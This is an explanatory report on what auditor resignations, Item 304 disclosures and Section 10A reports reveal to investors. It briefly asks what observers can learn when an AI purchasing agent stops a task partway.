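# Auditor resignations and disclosed disagreements as warning signals, and what they suggest for AI agents that withdraw

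## What does an auditor do, and what does it mean when one leaves?

An external auditor is an independent accounting firm that examines a company's yearly financial statements and publishes an audit opinion on whether those statements present the company's finances fairly. US public companies must have one. Most of what the auditor learns stays inside the company, and investors and lenders see little beyond the opinion, which runs to a few pages.

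Investors can see when an auditor leaves, because a US-listed company must report the change within four business days. The departing firm knew the books better than almost any other outsider, so investors and researchers have long asked whether a departure is a warning. The same question now applies to AI systems that carry out work for people, since they can also stop partway, and the people around them will want to know what that means.

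### Who pays, and who relies on the result

A company pays for its own audit. As the law firm Debevoise explains in *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026), the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and US stock exchange rules make the audit committee, a group of the company's directors, directly responsible for the auditor's appointment, pay and oversight. Most companies then ask shareholders to ratify the choice at the annual meeting. No US law requires this vote, and companies hold it partly because it helps the meeting reach a quorum.

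The audit committee keeps a chief executive from hiring and firing the auditor alone, but the company still pays the auditor. The auditor also works daily with the managers whose figures it is checking, and in some companies the chief executive and finance chief sign the engagement letter (the contract for the audit) while the committee gets a copy.

Most of the people who rely on an audit are outside the company being audited. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of US public companies, says they include existing and potential shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors. Under *AS 1000*, the PCAOB's standard on auditors' general duties, the auditor has a "fundamental obligation to protect investors" that goes beyond its relationship with management and the audit committee. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit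 firms, accepted in *What You Need to Know About the PCAOB's AS 1000 Proposed Rule* that auditors serve the public interest, but argued that their role "should not be confused with a legal duty owed to investors."

An auditor that thinks its client has booked revenue too early may lose the client if it insists on a correction. If it gives way, bondholders it has never met bear the loss. Independence rules reduce some of this pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, considers whether a relationship or service gives the auditor a shared or conflicting interest with the client, or has it audit its own work, act as management, or advocate for the client. But these rules don't address the audit fee, which creates the pressure in the first place.

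### The forms an opinion can take

In a clean (formally, "unqualified") opinion, the auditor concludes that the financial statements, taken as a whole, present the company's position fairly in all material respects. "Material" means, roughly, important enough to matter to a reasonable investor, and it depends on an item's nature as well as its size. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance," which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. The PCAOB's *AS 3101*, which governs clean reports, also requires the auditor to state that the financial statements are management's responsibility. A clean opinion covers only the accounts, so an auditor can give one and still add a paragraph about substantial doubt that the company will stay in business.

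An auditor gives some other opinion either because it believes the statements break accounting rules or because it could not get enough evidence to tell. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* contains model reports for these situations, and the invented companies in them show how the forms differ.

An auditor gives a qualified opinion when an error is material but contained. If a company has left certain leases out of its property and debts, for example, the auditor says the statements are fair "except for" the leases. (The PCAOB forbids softer wording such as "subject to," which it considers not clear or forceful enough.) An auditor gives an adverse opinion when it concludes that the statements do not present the company's position fairly. This could happen if a company carries its property at appraised value instead of cost and ignores certain deferred taxes, which misstates inventories, property and retained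 earnings. An auditor issues a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion and explaining why, when it lacks the evidence to form one. For example, a company may not have counted its inventory in either of the two years under audit, and the evidence for what it paid for older property may no longer exist. If the auditor's work has convinced it that the statements are materially wrong, it must give a qualified or adverse opinion instead of a disclaimer.

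When an auditor cannot get enough evidence, the PCAOB's *AS 1000* requires it either to disclaim an opinion or to withdraw from the engagement. The choice affects what outsiders learn. A disclaimer has to set out all the substantive reasons for it, in the auditor's own words. An auditor that withdraws publishes no opinion, so outsiders depend on what the company files about the change and on the auditor's letter in reply.

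### Controls, weaknesses and restatements

At many larger companies, the auditor also gives a second opinion, on internal control over financial reporting, meaning the routines, approvals and checks that are supposed to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* defines a "material weakness" as a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, in these controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. If there is even one material weakness, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on controls, unless someone has restricted the scope of its work.

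The accounts may still be right. If one employee can both create a supplier and pay it, the company has a weakness in its controls, whether or not anyone has used it. The auditor may still find by other means that this year's numbers are sound. The company can therefore receive a clean opinion on its statements and an adverse one on its controls.

In a restatement, a company corrects and reissues financial statements that were materially wrong. If the auditor's opinion on the old statements changes as a result, its updated report must give the date and type of the earlier opinion and the reasons for the change. The most serious cases, called "Big R" restatements, require a separate public filing. *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), by PCAOB staff, puts their rate at around 3 percent a year from 2005 to 2024. To test whether an auditor's departure signaled a problem, researchers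 often look for a later restatement or material weakness, since both leave a public record.

Fewer companies may soon need an auditor's opinion on their controls. The smallest class of listed companies, which the SEC calls "non-accelerated filers," is already exempt. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to widen that class. By the SEC's estimate, which the law firm Gibson Dunn reports, it would grow from 51.9 to 80.7 percent of registered companies, and 26.7 percent of companies would be newly exempt. The enlarged class would still hold only about 6.5 percent of publicly held share value, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Management would still have to assess its own controls, as the accounting firm Weaver notes in *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*. But if the SEC adopts the plan, auditors will publish one conclusion instead of two for many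 more small companies.

### Three ways to leave

US filings use three labels for an auditor's departure. In a dismissal, the company removes the auditor. In a resignation, the auditor quits. In a refusal to stand for re-election, the auditor declines another term, normally after finishing the current audit. The term "re-election" is used even though shareholders need not vote on the auditor. The labels show who formally made the decision but not why, and there are many ordinary reasons for a departure.

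A company may dismiss its auditor to get a lower fee, or because it has outgrown a local firm and needs one with offices abroad. It may want a fresh auditor simply to look independent, a motive listed by both Debevoise and Perkins Coie's *Auditors* (2023). Or it may have disagreed with the auditor about the accounts. Changing auditors creates extra work, especially for a company about to sell shares or bonds. It will need the former auditor's consent to reuse that firm's old reports, and may need letters of comfort (assurances about figures in the offering documents) from both the old firm and the new one.

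Auditors resign for several reasons. A firm may not have the staff for an audit, or may decide that the fee is too low for the risk of being sued over the client. Some firms deliberately cut their client lists. Ernst & Young, one of the "Big Four" that dominate the audits of large companies, went from 971 SEC-registered clients to 869 in a year as it sought to tailor its list, according to Accounting Today's *Big Four lose share of SEC audits*. Outsiders care most about the auditors who leave because they no longer trust what management tells them.

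Some auditor changes happen without the client or the auditor choosing to part. When audit firms merge, their clients can acquire a new auditor automatically. Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup* for 2025, drawn from the company's database of US filings, shows CBIZ taking on 168 SEC-registered clients, 152 of them from Marcum, whose audit business CBIZ had bought the previous November. Baker Tilly gained 63 clients in the same way when it merged with Moss Adams. Many of those companies may well have kept the same people doing the same audit under a new firm name. A regulator can also force clients to change auditors. In 2024 the SEC permanently suspended BF Borgers, which had ranked eighth by number of public company audits, and its clients had to find another auditor regardless of the state of their books.

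### How often it happens

Changing auditors is fairly common. PCAOB staff found that on average 11 percent of companies did so each year between 2005 and 2024, and the yearly figure stayed between 8 and 13 percent. The most recent figures on the share of departures that are resignations come from Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup Q2 2026* (2026), which covers April to June.

| Departing auditor | Dismissals | Resignations | Resignations as share of departures |
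|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four and six other global or national firms | 61 | 2 | 3% |
| Regional and local firms | 79 | 33 | 29% |
| All | 140 | 35 | 20% |

At this quarter's rate, there would be 700 auditor changes a year. Accounting Today's *Big Four hold onto their share of SEC market* gives a total of 6,050 SEC-registered companies for 2025, excluding shell companies formed to buy other businesses. The annual rate would therefore be between 11 and 12 percent, close to the long-run average. The two populations do not match exactly, but the quarter does not look unusual. By the same rough arithmetic, a company has about a 2 percent chance of its auditor resigning in a given year.

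The 20 percent figure covers only one quarter. Ideagen sorts every departure into one of two groups, so either group may include refusals to stand for re-election. The figure also does not separate resignations by cause, and some of the 35 resignations may be merger paperwork.

Among auditors that left, regional and local firms were about nine times as likely to have resigned as the ten larger firms. Small firms tend to have smaller and riskier clients, which could explain part of the gap. But large firms also choose to drop clients, as Ernst & Young did, so their resignations may be rare partly because of how the auditor and client agree to describe the departure. Either way, most resignations in US filings are by small auditors.

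### When the one who stops is an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks on behalf of another party, its principal. Its overseer is the party responsible for supervising it, who may also be the principal. A counterparty is an outside party that deals with the agent.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent negotiates with a supplier for two days, exchanges draft terms, and then stops. The manufacturer may have cancelled the order or found a cheaper source. The agent may have run out of budget or crashed. It may also have refused to accept something in the deal, such as an instruction to misstate where the parts will end up. The supplier sees the same thing in every case, and so might an overseer who has only a record that the task ended.

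The supplier is in a similar position to a bondholder who learns that an auditor has left, but the bondholder can look up a public filing that states the kind of departure and must disclose certain disputes. The supplier may have no such record. If an AI agent stops working for its principal, what could the others learn from that?

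## What must a company disclose when its auditor leaves?

That bondholder can read the company's public Form 8-K, the short report that US-listed companies use for news they must disclose before the next quarterly report. Item 4.01 of the form covers a change of auditor. It sets the filing deadline and refers the company to Item 304 of Regulation S-K for what the filing must contain. Regulation S-K is the SEC's set of rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements.

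The company writes this filing. Neither Form 8-K nor Regulation S-K requires it to say why the auditor left, and companies often don't, as Thomson Reuters (2015) noted in a guide written with lawyers at Sidley Austin. Under Item 304, the company instead answers narrower questions, including whether there was a dispute over the accounts and whether the auditor had warned the company about its controls. The auditor can then state publicly whether it agrees with the answers.

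### When the clock starts

The four-business-day limit applies to all three kinds of departure. It also applies when a significant subsidiary loses its own auditor, if the main auditor relied on that firm's work. A company can't wait to disclose the departure in its annual report, even if that report is due the same week, according to the law firm Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*.

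The rules don't define when an auditor has left. For a dismissal, many companies count the disclosure period from the audit committee's vote. For a resignation, many count from the day the letter arrives, but some wait until the board accepts it. Thomson Reuters points to SEC guidance on a similar problem, the resignation of directors, under which the period starts when the company receives notice, whether or not the notice is in writing or needs acceptance. By that standard, a phone call could start the period if the auditor gave notice of a decision to leave. The SEC leaves it to the facts of each case whether a conversation counts as such notice.

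Hiring the next auditor is a separate event that the company must also report within four business days. Companies usually try to appoint a successor quickly enough to report both events in one filing.

Some changes that trigger a filing have little to do with the auditor's view of its client. Cooley notes that a company moving to an affiliate of its old audit firm must report the change if the affiliate is a different legal entity. A private company that goes public by merging into a listed one must also report a change, unless the same firm audited both. Foreign companies that file annual reports on Form 20-F disclose a change of auditor in that report, so their investors may not learn of it for months.

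### The label, the committee and the old opinions

The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a staff guide, requires the filing to state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed, and to give the date. Cooley warns companies against phrases like "parted ways," which leave the reader to guess who ended the relationship.

The only reason for a departure that a company must disclose is that the PCAOB revoked the auditor's registration, which the auditor needs to audit US public companies. SEC staff (2011) considered this disclosure necessary to understand the company's label for the departure.

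The company also states whether its board or audit committee recommended or approved the change. The audit committee is responsible for appointing the auditor, so a dismissal it had not approved would itself be a warning.

The company must also disclose any adverse, qualified or modified opinion, or any disclaimer, that the auditor gave on its last two years of financial statements. The serious ones should rarely appear here. The SEC requires a clear opinion that the accounts follow accounting rules, so according to its manual, a company cannot normally meet its annual filing duty with an adverse opinion, a disclaimer or an "except for" opinion. A company facing a qualified opinion therefore has a strong incentive to correct the accounts or find another auditor. Much of the bad news that an auditor could put in an opinion never reaches the public in that form, which is one reason to look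 at departures.

In a going-concern paragraph, the auditor expresses substantial doubt that the company will stay in business. A company can file accounts that include this paragraph, but it counts as a modification that the company must mention when the auditor leaves. Companies often got this wrong. The Center for Audit Quality reported in *SEC Issues New CDIs Regarding Changes in Accountants* (2011) that this disclosure was one of the two subjects SEC staff commented on most often when they reviewed filings about auditor changes.

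A company must disclose disagreements and reportable events from its two latest fiscal years and the "subsequent interim period," which runs up to the day the auditor leaves. If the period ended with the last quarter, the company could omit the final weeks, when a dispute that drove the auditor out would probably have been at its worst.

### What counts as a disagreement

Under Item 304, a disagreement is a difference of opinion about accounting principles or practices, disclosure in the financial statements, or the scope or procedure of the audit. The two sides need not have argued, but the auditor must have been prepared to mention the subject in its report if it had not been settled to the auditor's satisfaction.

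Item 304's definition of a disagreement excludes two kinds of difference. The first is a difference between people below the "decision-making level," which means the people responsible for the company's financial statements and those at the audit firm responsible for its report. A dispute between a junior auditor and a bookkeeper therefore doesn't count. The second is an initial difference based on incomplete facts or preliminary information, if further facts then settled it to the auditor's satisfaction. For example, if an auditor objects in March to a sale that seems to have no contract behind it, then drops the objection in April after seeing the signed contract, the company doesn't have to report the objection.

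A dispute still counts as a disagreement if the company simply gives in. Say a manufacturer wants to count $4 million of goods as sold when it ships them to a distributor that can still return them. The auditor insists on waiting until the distributor resells them. The finance chief thinks the auditor is wrong but changes the accounts, and the auditor issues a clean opinion. The SEC's manual requires a company to report a dispute whether or not it was resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. Thomson Reuters and Cooley both describe the duty too narrowly, as covering "unresolved" matters, so a company that relied on their summaries could leave out a dispute that it had lost.

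For each disagreement, the company must publicly disclose the subject and whether the board or one of its committees discussed it with the former auditor. It must also disclose whether it has allowed the former auditor to answer the new auditor's questions about the disagreement in full and, if not, what limit it has set and why.

If there were no disagreements, the company must state that too. An ordinary filing therefore includes a sentence denying any disagreement, and the company is responsible for its accuracy.

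### The four reportable events

A reportable event is a warning that the auditor gave the company, and it counts whether or not the company disputed it. There are four kinds:

1. The company lacks the internal controls it needs to produce reliable financial statements.
2. Information has come to light that leaves the auditor unable to rely on management's representations, or unwilling to be associated with the statements management has prepared.
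3. The auditor needs to expand its audit significantly, or has found something that might undermine past or future accounts if it looked further, and it did not do this work before it left.
4. The auditor has concluded that something it found materially affects the reliability of past or future accounts, or of its own earlier report, and the company had not resolved the matter to its satisfaction by the time it left.

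An auditor that suspects a client of inventing customers, and leaves before checking, has given a warning about unfinished work. If it has checked and found that the customers do not exist, it has reached a conclusion about the accounts. The next auditor needs to know which of these happened to decide whether to start an investigation or use the results of one.

Suppose an auditor tells a retailer's audit committee that the company has no reliable count of the stock in its warehouses. The committee agrees at once and pays for a new system. The company has no disagreement to disclose, but it does have a reportable event, because the auditor warned it that its controls were inadequate. The event is still reportable if the company fixes the problem before the auditor leaves, as SEC staff (2011) explained in answers on Item 304.

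Under the same answers, an auditor's warning about controls is a reportable event if the auditor told the company that it had a "material weakness." A "significant deficiency," a less serious flaw, is not enough by itself, but it can lead to a reportable event if, for example, it made the auditor want to expand the audit significantly. The SEC's May 2026 plan to exempt more companies from an auditor's opinion on their controls would not remove this disclosure duty, but auditors that test controls less will probably find fewer weaknesses to warn about.

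A company that had no disagreements with its departing auditor must say so, but, oddly, a company that had no reportable events doesn't have to. If a filing doesn't mention reportable events, readers have to infer that there were none. If that inference is wrong, they have no false statement to point to.

A bigger limitation is that an event is reportable only if the auditor *advised* the company of it. The advice can be oral, and a remark from the partner in charge of the audit is generally enough. But if the partner stopped trusting the chief executive and resigned without telling anyone at the company why, there was no reportable event. The company can then file a complete and accurate 8-K that doesn't mention the partner's suspicion.

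### Asking the next auditor first

Opinion shopping means changing auditors to find one that will accept a disputed accounting treatment. Item 304 addresses this practice by requiring the company to disclose certain conversations it had with its new auditor before hiring that firm.

The duty to disclose consultations with the new firm covers the same two years and interim period. It applies if the company asked the new firm how to account for a particular transaction, or what kind of audit opinion it might receive, and the answer was an important factor in the company's decision. It also applies if the company consulted the new firm on any matter involved in a disagreement or reportable event with the old one. In either case, the company must identify the issue and describe the new auditor's view, attaching it if it was in writing. It must also say whether it consulted the former auditor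 on the same issue and, if so, what that auditor thought, which lets readers compare the two views.

The new auditor can review this disclosure before the company files it, and may write to the SEC to correct or clarify the company's description of the auditor's views. According to Thomson Reuters, companies usually draft the filing so that no letter is needed.

When there were no consultations, most companies voluntarily say so. PLI, a legal training organization, reproduces a typical example from 2008, in which a company stated that it had not consulted its new auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, on any of the listed matters. Such a statement covers only the firm the company hired. A company could ask three other firms about a disputed sale, hear "no" from each, and not have to disclose those conversations under this part of the rule.

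Item 304 also covers accounting after the switch. If the company had a disagreement or reportable event with its old auditor, and then accounts for similar material transactions in a way the old auditor would apparently have rejected, it must describe the issue and show how the old auditor's method would have changed the financial statements. This is the only part of Item 304 that can give investors a figure, for example that profit would have been $3 million lower under the old auditor's method.

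### The former auditor's letter

The company must send its former auditor a copy of the disclosures no later than the day it files them. It must also ask for a letter to the SEC saying whether the auditor agrees with the company's statements and, if not, where it disagrees. The company files the letter as Exhibit 16 to its Form 8-K.

If the auditor's letter isn't ready when the company files its 8-K, the company must request it in time to file it within ten business days of the 8-K. The company must file the letter within two business days of receiving it, even if the ten days are not up. An auditor with serious concerns can send an interim letter first, which the company must also file within two business days. These deadlines also appear in the small-company version of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure*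 (2007), which the SEC has since merged into Regulation S-K.

Under Item 304, the company must ask the auditor for a letter, but the auditor doesn't have to write one. If the auditor refuses, the company should disclose the refusal, according to SEC staff (2008). If the company later amends its 8-K for any reason, it must file a new letter on the revised text, so it can't get the auditor's agreement to one version and then publish another.

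Most companies try to avoid a public contradiction by showing the auditor a draft of the disclosure. This helps because the auditor can insist on corrections before publication. But the auditor's letter of agreement may then reflect a negotiation over wording, in which the auditor accepted text it couldn't call false.

The auditor also responds only to what the company has written. An auditor can dispute a company's claim that it changed firms to save money, but has nothing to dispute if the company gives no reason. So the letter rule, which is meant to keep companies honest, gives them one more reason to leave out the explanation.

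The company must repeat its disclosures in the proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting. If the former auditor considers them wrong or incomplete, it can add a short statement there. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, that statement is expected to be no longer than 200 words.

A departed auditor may also tell the company that investors should no longer rely on one of the auditor's earlier reports. The company must then file a separate notice under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, describe what the auditor told it and attach any written notice it received. According to Thomson Reuters, this often accompanies a resignation or dismissal.

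### An invented departure, day by day

Harrow Valve is an imaginary listed company whose fiscal year ends in December, and its auditor is Pell. In June 2026, the Pell partner in charge of the audit phones Harrow's finance chief to say that $9 million of valves, shipped to a distributor that can return them, should not count as revenue yet. The finance chief refuses to change the accounts. In July he asks another firm, Marlow, which tells him over lunch that the revenue looks fine. Pell resigns on August 3.

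| Date | Who writes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mon., Aug. 3 | Pell | Emails its resignation to Harrow, which starts the clock. |
| Fri., Aug. 7 | Harrow | Files its 8-K on the last permitted day. It reports a resignation and denies any disagreement. Pell receives a copy. |
| Tue., Aug. 18 | Pell | Sends Harrow a letter addressed to the SEC, which disputes the denial and describes the June call. |
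| Thu., Aug. 20 | Harrow | Reaches the last day for filing Pell's letter. |
| Tue., Aug. 25 | Harrow | Amends its 8-K to describe the disagreement, and must ask Pell for a new letter. |
| Mon., Sept. 14 | Harrow | Hires Marlow. |
| Fri., Sept. 18 | Harrow | Reaches the last day for reporting the hire. It must disclose the July lunch, Marlow's view and Pell's. Marlow may add a letter. |
| March 2027 | Harrow | Publishes its annual report. If it has counted the shipments as revenue, it must show the effect of Pell's method. |

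Pell can contradict Harrow's account of the dispute, and Marlow can contradict its account of the lunch. Harrow can change its account, but each new version goes back to Pell. Until August 20, however, investors may have only Harrow's false denial to rely on. They may never see the resignation email, because Item 304 does not require Harrow to publish it.

The outcome also depends on the June phone call. If the partner had kept his doubts to himself and Pell had resigned citing a staff shortage, Harrow could have truthfully denied any disagreement and Pell would have had to agree. In the more common case, Harrow would have shown Pell a draft in the first week of August, Pell would have objected, and the dispute would have appeared in the original filing.

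### What readers get from fixed wording

Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro Computer in October 2024. It wrote to the company that it could no longer rely on management's representations and was unwilling to be associated with management's financial statements. This language closely followed the wording of the reportable event about trust in management.

A reader who knows Item 304 can immediately recognize what a letter like this means. The auditor no longer believes what the company's managers tell it, or won't put its name next to their figures, and it can't continue an audit on those terms. This is a different problem from a fee dispute or a weak system for counting stock. The company would have trouble passing it off as a difference in approach, because Item 304 lists the event and requires the company to disclose it.

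Standard phrases also help the auditor, which can use the SEC's wording instead of having to write and defend an accusation of its own. Because every company works from the same list, investors can compare departures across thousands of companies, and researchers can group them and check what happened next.

The wording reveals little about the facts, though. The same phrase would apply whether the auditor stopped relying on management because it caught the chief executive lying about a contract or because the finance department kept handing over late, incomplete documents. Readers learn roughly how serious the problem is but have to find out elsewhere what it was.

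### How the rules came about

Until the mid-1970s, a company had to report a change of auditor only when it hired a new one. If its old auditor quit in a dispute, the company could delay the news by leaving the post empty. The SEC closed this gap with Accounting Series Release 165, which required a report once the old auditor left. This was probably the most valuable change to these rules for outsiders, because the company could no longer choose when to release the bad news.

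The duty to disclose consultations with the incoming auditor comes from the SEC's 1988 effort to address opinion shopping. Before then, a company could present a change of auditor as routine even if the new firm had already given it the accounting answer it wanted.

In September 2003, companies had five business days to report a change of auditor. *Report of Changes in Independent Accountants* (Stachnik, 2003), by the SEC's inspector general, reviewed how the agency made sure it received these reports on time. The auditors' professional body also required a departing auditor to send a letter to the company and the SEC's chief accountant, so the SEC could spot a company that had not filed. In 2004 the SEC cut the deadline to four business days.

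### The 2026 review

Item 304 may change. In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a comprehensive review of Regulation S-K to limit it to information that matters to a reasonable investor. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he put executive pay first and said the staff would then take up the other requirements, which include Item 304, although he did not name it.

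So far the SEC's revisions have focused on topics other than auditor departures. The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Extensive Changes to Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November 2026 the SEC proposed to rewrite Item 402, which covers executive pay. The SEC's staff have also been revising their published answers to questions about the rules. Ervine (2026) lists the October 21 batch in *Our Proxy Disclosure & Executive Compensation Conferences*. These answers deal with matters such as acquisitions, impairments and management's reports on internal controls, and none concerns Item 4.01 or Item 304. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), describes what appears to be a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K and expects final rules on some of the SEC's existing proposals in early 2027.

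A&O Shearman also sees a shift toward "principles-based" disclosure, in which companies judge for themselves what is important enough to tell investors. Item 304 instead requires every company to answer a fixed list of questions. If companies had to mention only the disagreements they considered material, an investor who found none mentioned could no longer tell whether there had been no dispute or the company had considered it too minor to report. That is a reason to keep the fixed list, although most of the answers are dull in a routine change of auditor, and a reviewer looking for text to cut could reasonably ask why thousands of companies should have to deny disagreements they never had.

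## When can an auditor report its reasons itself?

The former auditor's letter only responds to what the company has written. US law has a separate procedure for an auditor that believes its client has broken the law and won't put things right. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, can require the auditor to send its findings directly to the SEC, though investors don't get to read them.

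### From a suspicion to the SEC

Section 10A covers more than accounting fraud. The statute, codified at *§ 78j–1* of the U.S. Code, defines an illegal act as any act or omission that violates a law or a rule with the force of law, such as paying a bribe or forging an invoice. The auditor must respond to any information that such an act has or may have occurred, even if the act seems too small to affect the accounts.

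The auditor first decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. If so, it considers the possible effect on the financial statements, including fines, penalties and damages. It must tell the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. If the company then investigates and corrects its accounts, Section 10A doesn't require anyone to tell the SEC.

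The auditor must go to the full board if it reaches three conclusions:

1. The illegal act makes a material difference to the accounts.
2. Top managers have not put things right in good time, and the board has not made them do so.
3. The auditor can reasonably expect this failure to justify a non-standard audit report or its own resignation.

Once the board receives the auditor's report, the company has one business day to notify the SEC and must give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive its copy in time, it must either resign or send the SEC its report within one more business day.

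The next paragraph of the statute requires an auditor that resigns at this point to send the report as well, so resigning is not an alternative to reporting. Otherwise an auditor could avoid accusing its client by quitting, and the SEC would lose the information. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programs for Congress, also says in *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) that Section 10A still applies if the auditor resigns.

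Suppose Pell, the invented auditor of Harrow Valve, finds that Harrow's sales chief forged several large contracts, and the directors refuse to correct the accounts. Pell reports to the board on a Monday. Harrow must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If Pell hasn't received a copy of that notice by the end of Tuesday, it must send the SEC its own report by Wednesday. If Pell also resigns on Wednesday, Harrow's Form 8-K announcing the resignation isn't due until the following Tuesday. The SEC could know about the forgery almost a week before investors learn that Pell has left.

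An auditor that quits earlier may have nothing to report. If Pell resigned while it only suspected forgery, it would not have reached the three conclusions that trigger a report to the board. It would still have had to tell management and the audit committee what it had found, and that warning could be a reportable event under Item 304. But the text of Section 10A does not clearly require an auditor to stay and finish the investigation.

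The statute also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over any finding, conclusion or statement in a report it sends to the SEC under this procedure. Without that protection, an auditor would have to weigh its duty to report against the cost of being sued by a client it had accused of a crime. The clause doesn't mention the former auditor's public letter, so an auditor that repeats the accusation there can't rely on this protection. The SEC can still fine an auditor that willfully fails to report, along with anyone else who caused the failure.

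### What the SEC receives

Rule 10A-1 sets out how the reports reach the SEC. In the version that FindLaw publishes, the company must send written notice to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant. The notice must identify the company and the auditor and give the date the board received the auditor's report. The company can attach the report or a summary that describes the likely illegal act and its possible effect on the accounts, and it can add its own views.

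So even here, the SEC may read the company's version first. The auditor gets a copy of the notice and would notice if the summary played down the forgery, but Rule 10A-1 contains no procedure for correcting it. The auditor's full report is certain to reach the SEC only if the company misses its deadline. If the company chooses to attach the full report, the auditor keeps its protection from private suits.

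The SEC treats the notices and reports as investigative records, so the public can't obtain them through a freedom of information request while that status lasts. The company must still file its Form 8-K and make the Item 304 disclosures, and a confidential report doesn't replace the former auditor's letter.

The SEC defended this secrecy in its *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025), written to justify the paperwork that the rule creates. Most SEC forms are meant to inform the markets, but Section 10A reports are mainly for the SEC's investigators. Congress wanted the agency to have the information before the company had finished its "more deliberately crafted public disclosures." The SEC also thinks investors benefit indirectly, because a company or auditor is unlikely to publish something that contradicts what the SEC already has in confidence.

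That is plausible for outright lies, but a public filing can be consistent with a confidential report and still omit most of it. Harrow could disclose, in the standard words of Item 304, that Pell had stopped relying on management's representations, and investors would not know that the SEC had a description of forged contracts.

### About five reports a year

Auditors and companies have rarely used the procedure. It first applied to fiscal years that began in 1996, and by mid-December 1999 the SEC had received six reports. It received 23 more by May 15, 2003, when the GAO's count ended, for a total of 29. The reports concerned matters such as improper revenue recognition, undisclosed expenses for stock options and unusual transactions in stock warrants.

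SEC officials told the GAO that they investigated every report. By May 2003, the SEC had brought actions against 8 of the 29 companies and was still investigating 10. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had shut down, had very few assets or was no longer publicly traded. Some companies had satisfied the SEC by taking corrective steps, such as having someone review their quarterly accounts. This is a high rate of follow-up for a warning signal, although an investigation doesn't establish that the auditor was right.

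Use has not grown much since. The SEC's 2025 statement gives an average of about five reports a year over the 29 years of the requirement, the same average as in the SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2014* (2014), though these rounded figures are too coarse to show a trend. The SEC let its formal approval to collect the reports lapse in 2021 because it receives fewer than ten a year, which is too few for the paperwork law to apply, according to its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025).

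At the rate seen in the second quarter of 2026, about 140 auditors of SEC-registered companies would resign in a year. Even if every Section 10A report came with a resignation, only about one resignation in 28 would involve a report.

The accounting profession has a reassuring explanation for why reports are rare. Its main US body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), told the GAO that companies usually deal with illegal acts once the auditor raises them, often with lawyers' help, so the matter never reaches the SEC. The SEC partly supports this explanation. It describes the reporting threshold as high and thinks the procedure gives auditors extra leverage over management. An auditor can warn a reluctant finance chief that the SEC will soon hear about the accounts if they aren't corrected. If that threat usually works, few reports will be needed.

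When the GAO first looked into the matter, SEC staff thought that auditors might sometimes be deciding that they didn't have to report, according to the GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A*, published in 2000. The AICPA rejected every explanation the SEC staff offered except that management had resolved the problem. Representative John Dingell, who had requested the 2003 count, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the House Energy and Commerce Democrats. He also complained that the 1995 law had made it harder for defrauded investors to hold companies and their accountants responsible.

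The count alone can't settle this, because there is no report either when a company fixes its accounts under pressure or when its auditor looks away. There is some evidence that auditors did look away. By May 2003, the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for allegedly failing to report illegal acts, or about one for every four reports it had received. Six had settled, five with suspensions of 1 to 10 years and one with fines. The SEC can only act on failures it discovers, so the true number of failures was probably higher.

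Reports also became more frequent around the first of those actions, in October 2000, rising from fewer than two a year before 2000 to almost seven a year afterward. Fear of punishment could explain the increase, but auditors may also have had more to report, since these were the years of Enron and other large accounting scandals.

### Telling the SEC that an audit has ended

An auditor that has found no crime also has to write to the SEC when it leaves. As the GAO described it in 2003, the professional rule gave the auditor five business days to write to the client and the SEC's chief accountant, and covered all three kinds of departure. The letter only had to state that the relationship had ended, so an auditor could comply in one sentence without giving a reason.

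The SEC used these letters to catch missing 8-Ks, and the GAO found that the chief accountant's staff also checked the letters for possible Section 10A cases that no one had reported. Another SEC division reviewed every 8-K about a change of auditor and asked companies for more information when a filing was unclear. Companies made about 2,800 of these filings in fiscal 2002, roughly half of them because Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed.

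The rule applied only to firms that belonged to the AICPA's section for auditors of SEC-registered companies. The PCAOB replaced it with *AS 1310*, which, according to the Federal Register, keeps the old requirement and applies it to all firms registered with the PCAOB. This could matter most for small audit firms, which account for most resignations.

AS 1310 belongs to a package of rules built around QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms manage the quality of their work. The package was due to take effect in December 2025, but PCAOB (2025) postponed it to December 15, 2026. The board's interim quality control rules stay in force until then (WilmerHale, *PCAOB Delays Implementation of QC 1000 Until December 2026*, 2025). Bramwell (2026) reports that the SEC gave final approval to QC 1000 on November 2, with the December date unchanged (*SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant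 Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

### What the next auditor can ask

A departing auditor may be willing to tell its successor things that it won't put in a public letter. Under the PCAOB's AS 2610, a new auditor of a US public company must question the old one before finally accepting the job. It must ask about management's integrity, about disagreements and about why the old firm thinks the change happened. Item 304 doesn't require the company to disclose the old firm's view of the reason.

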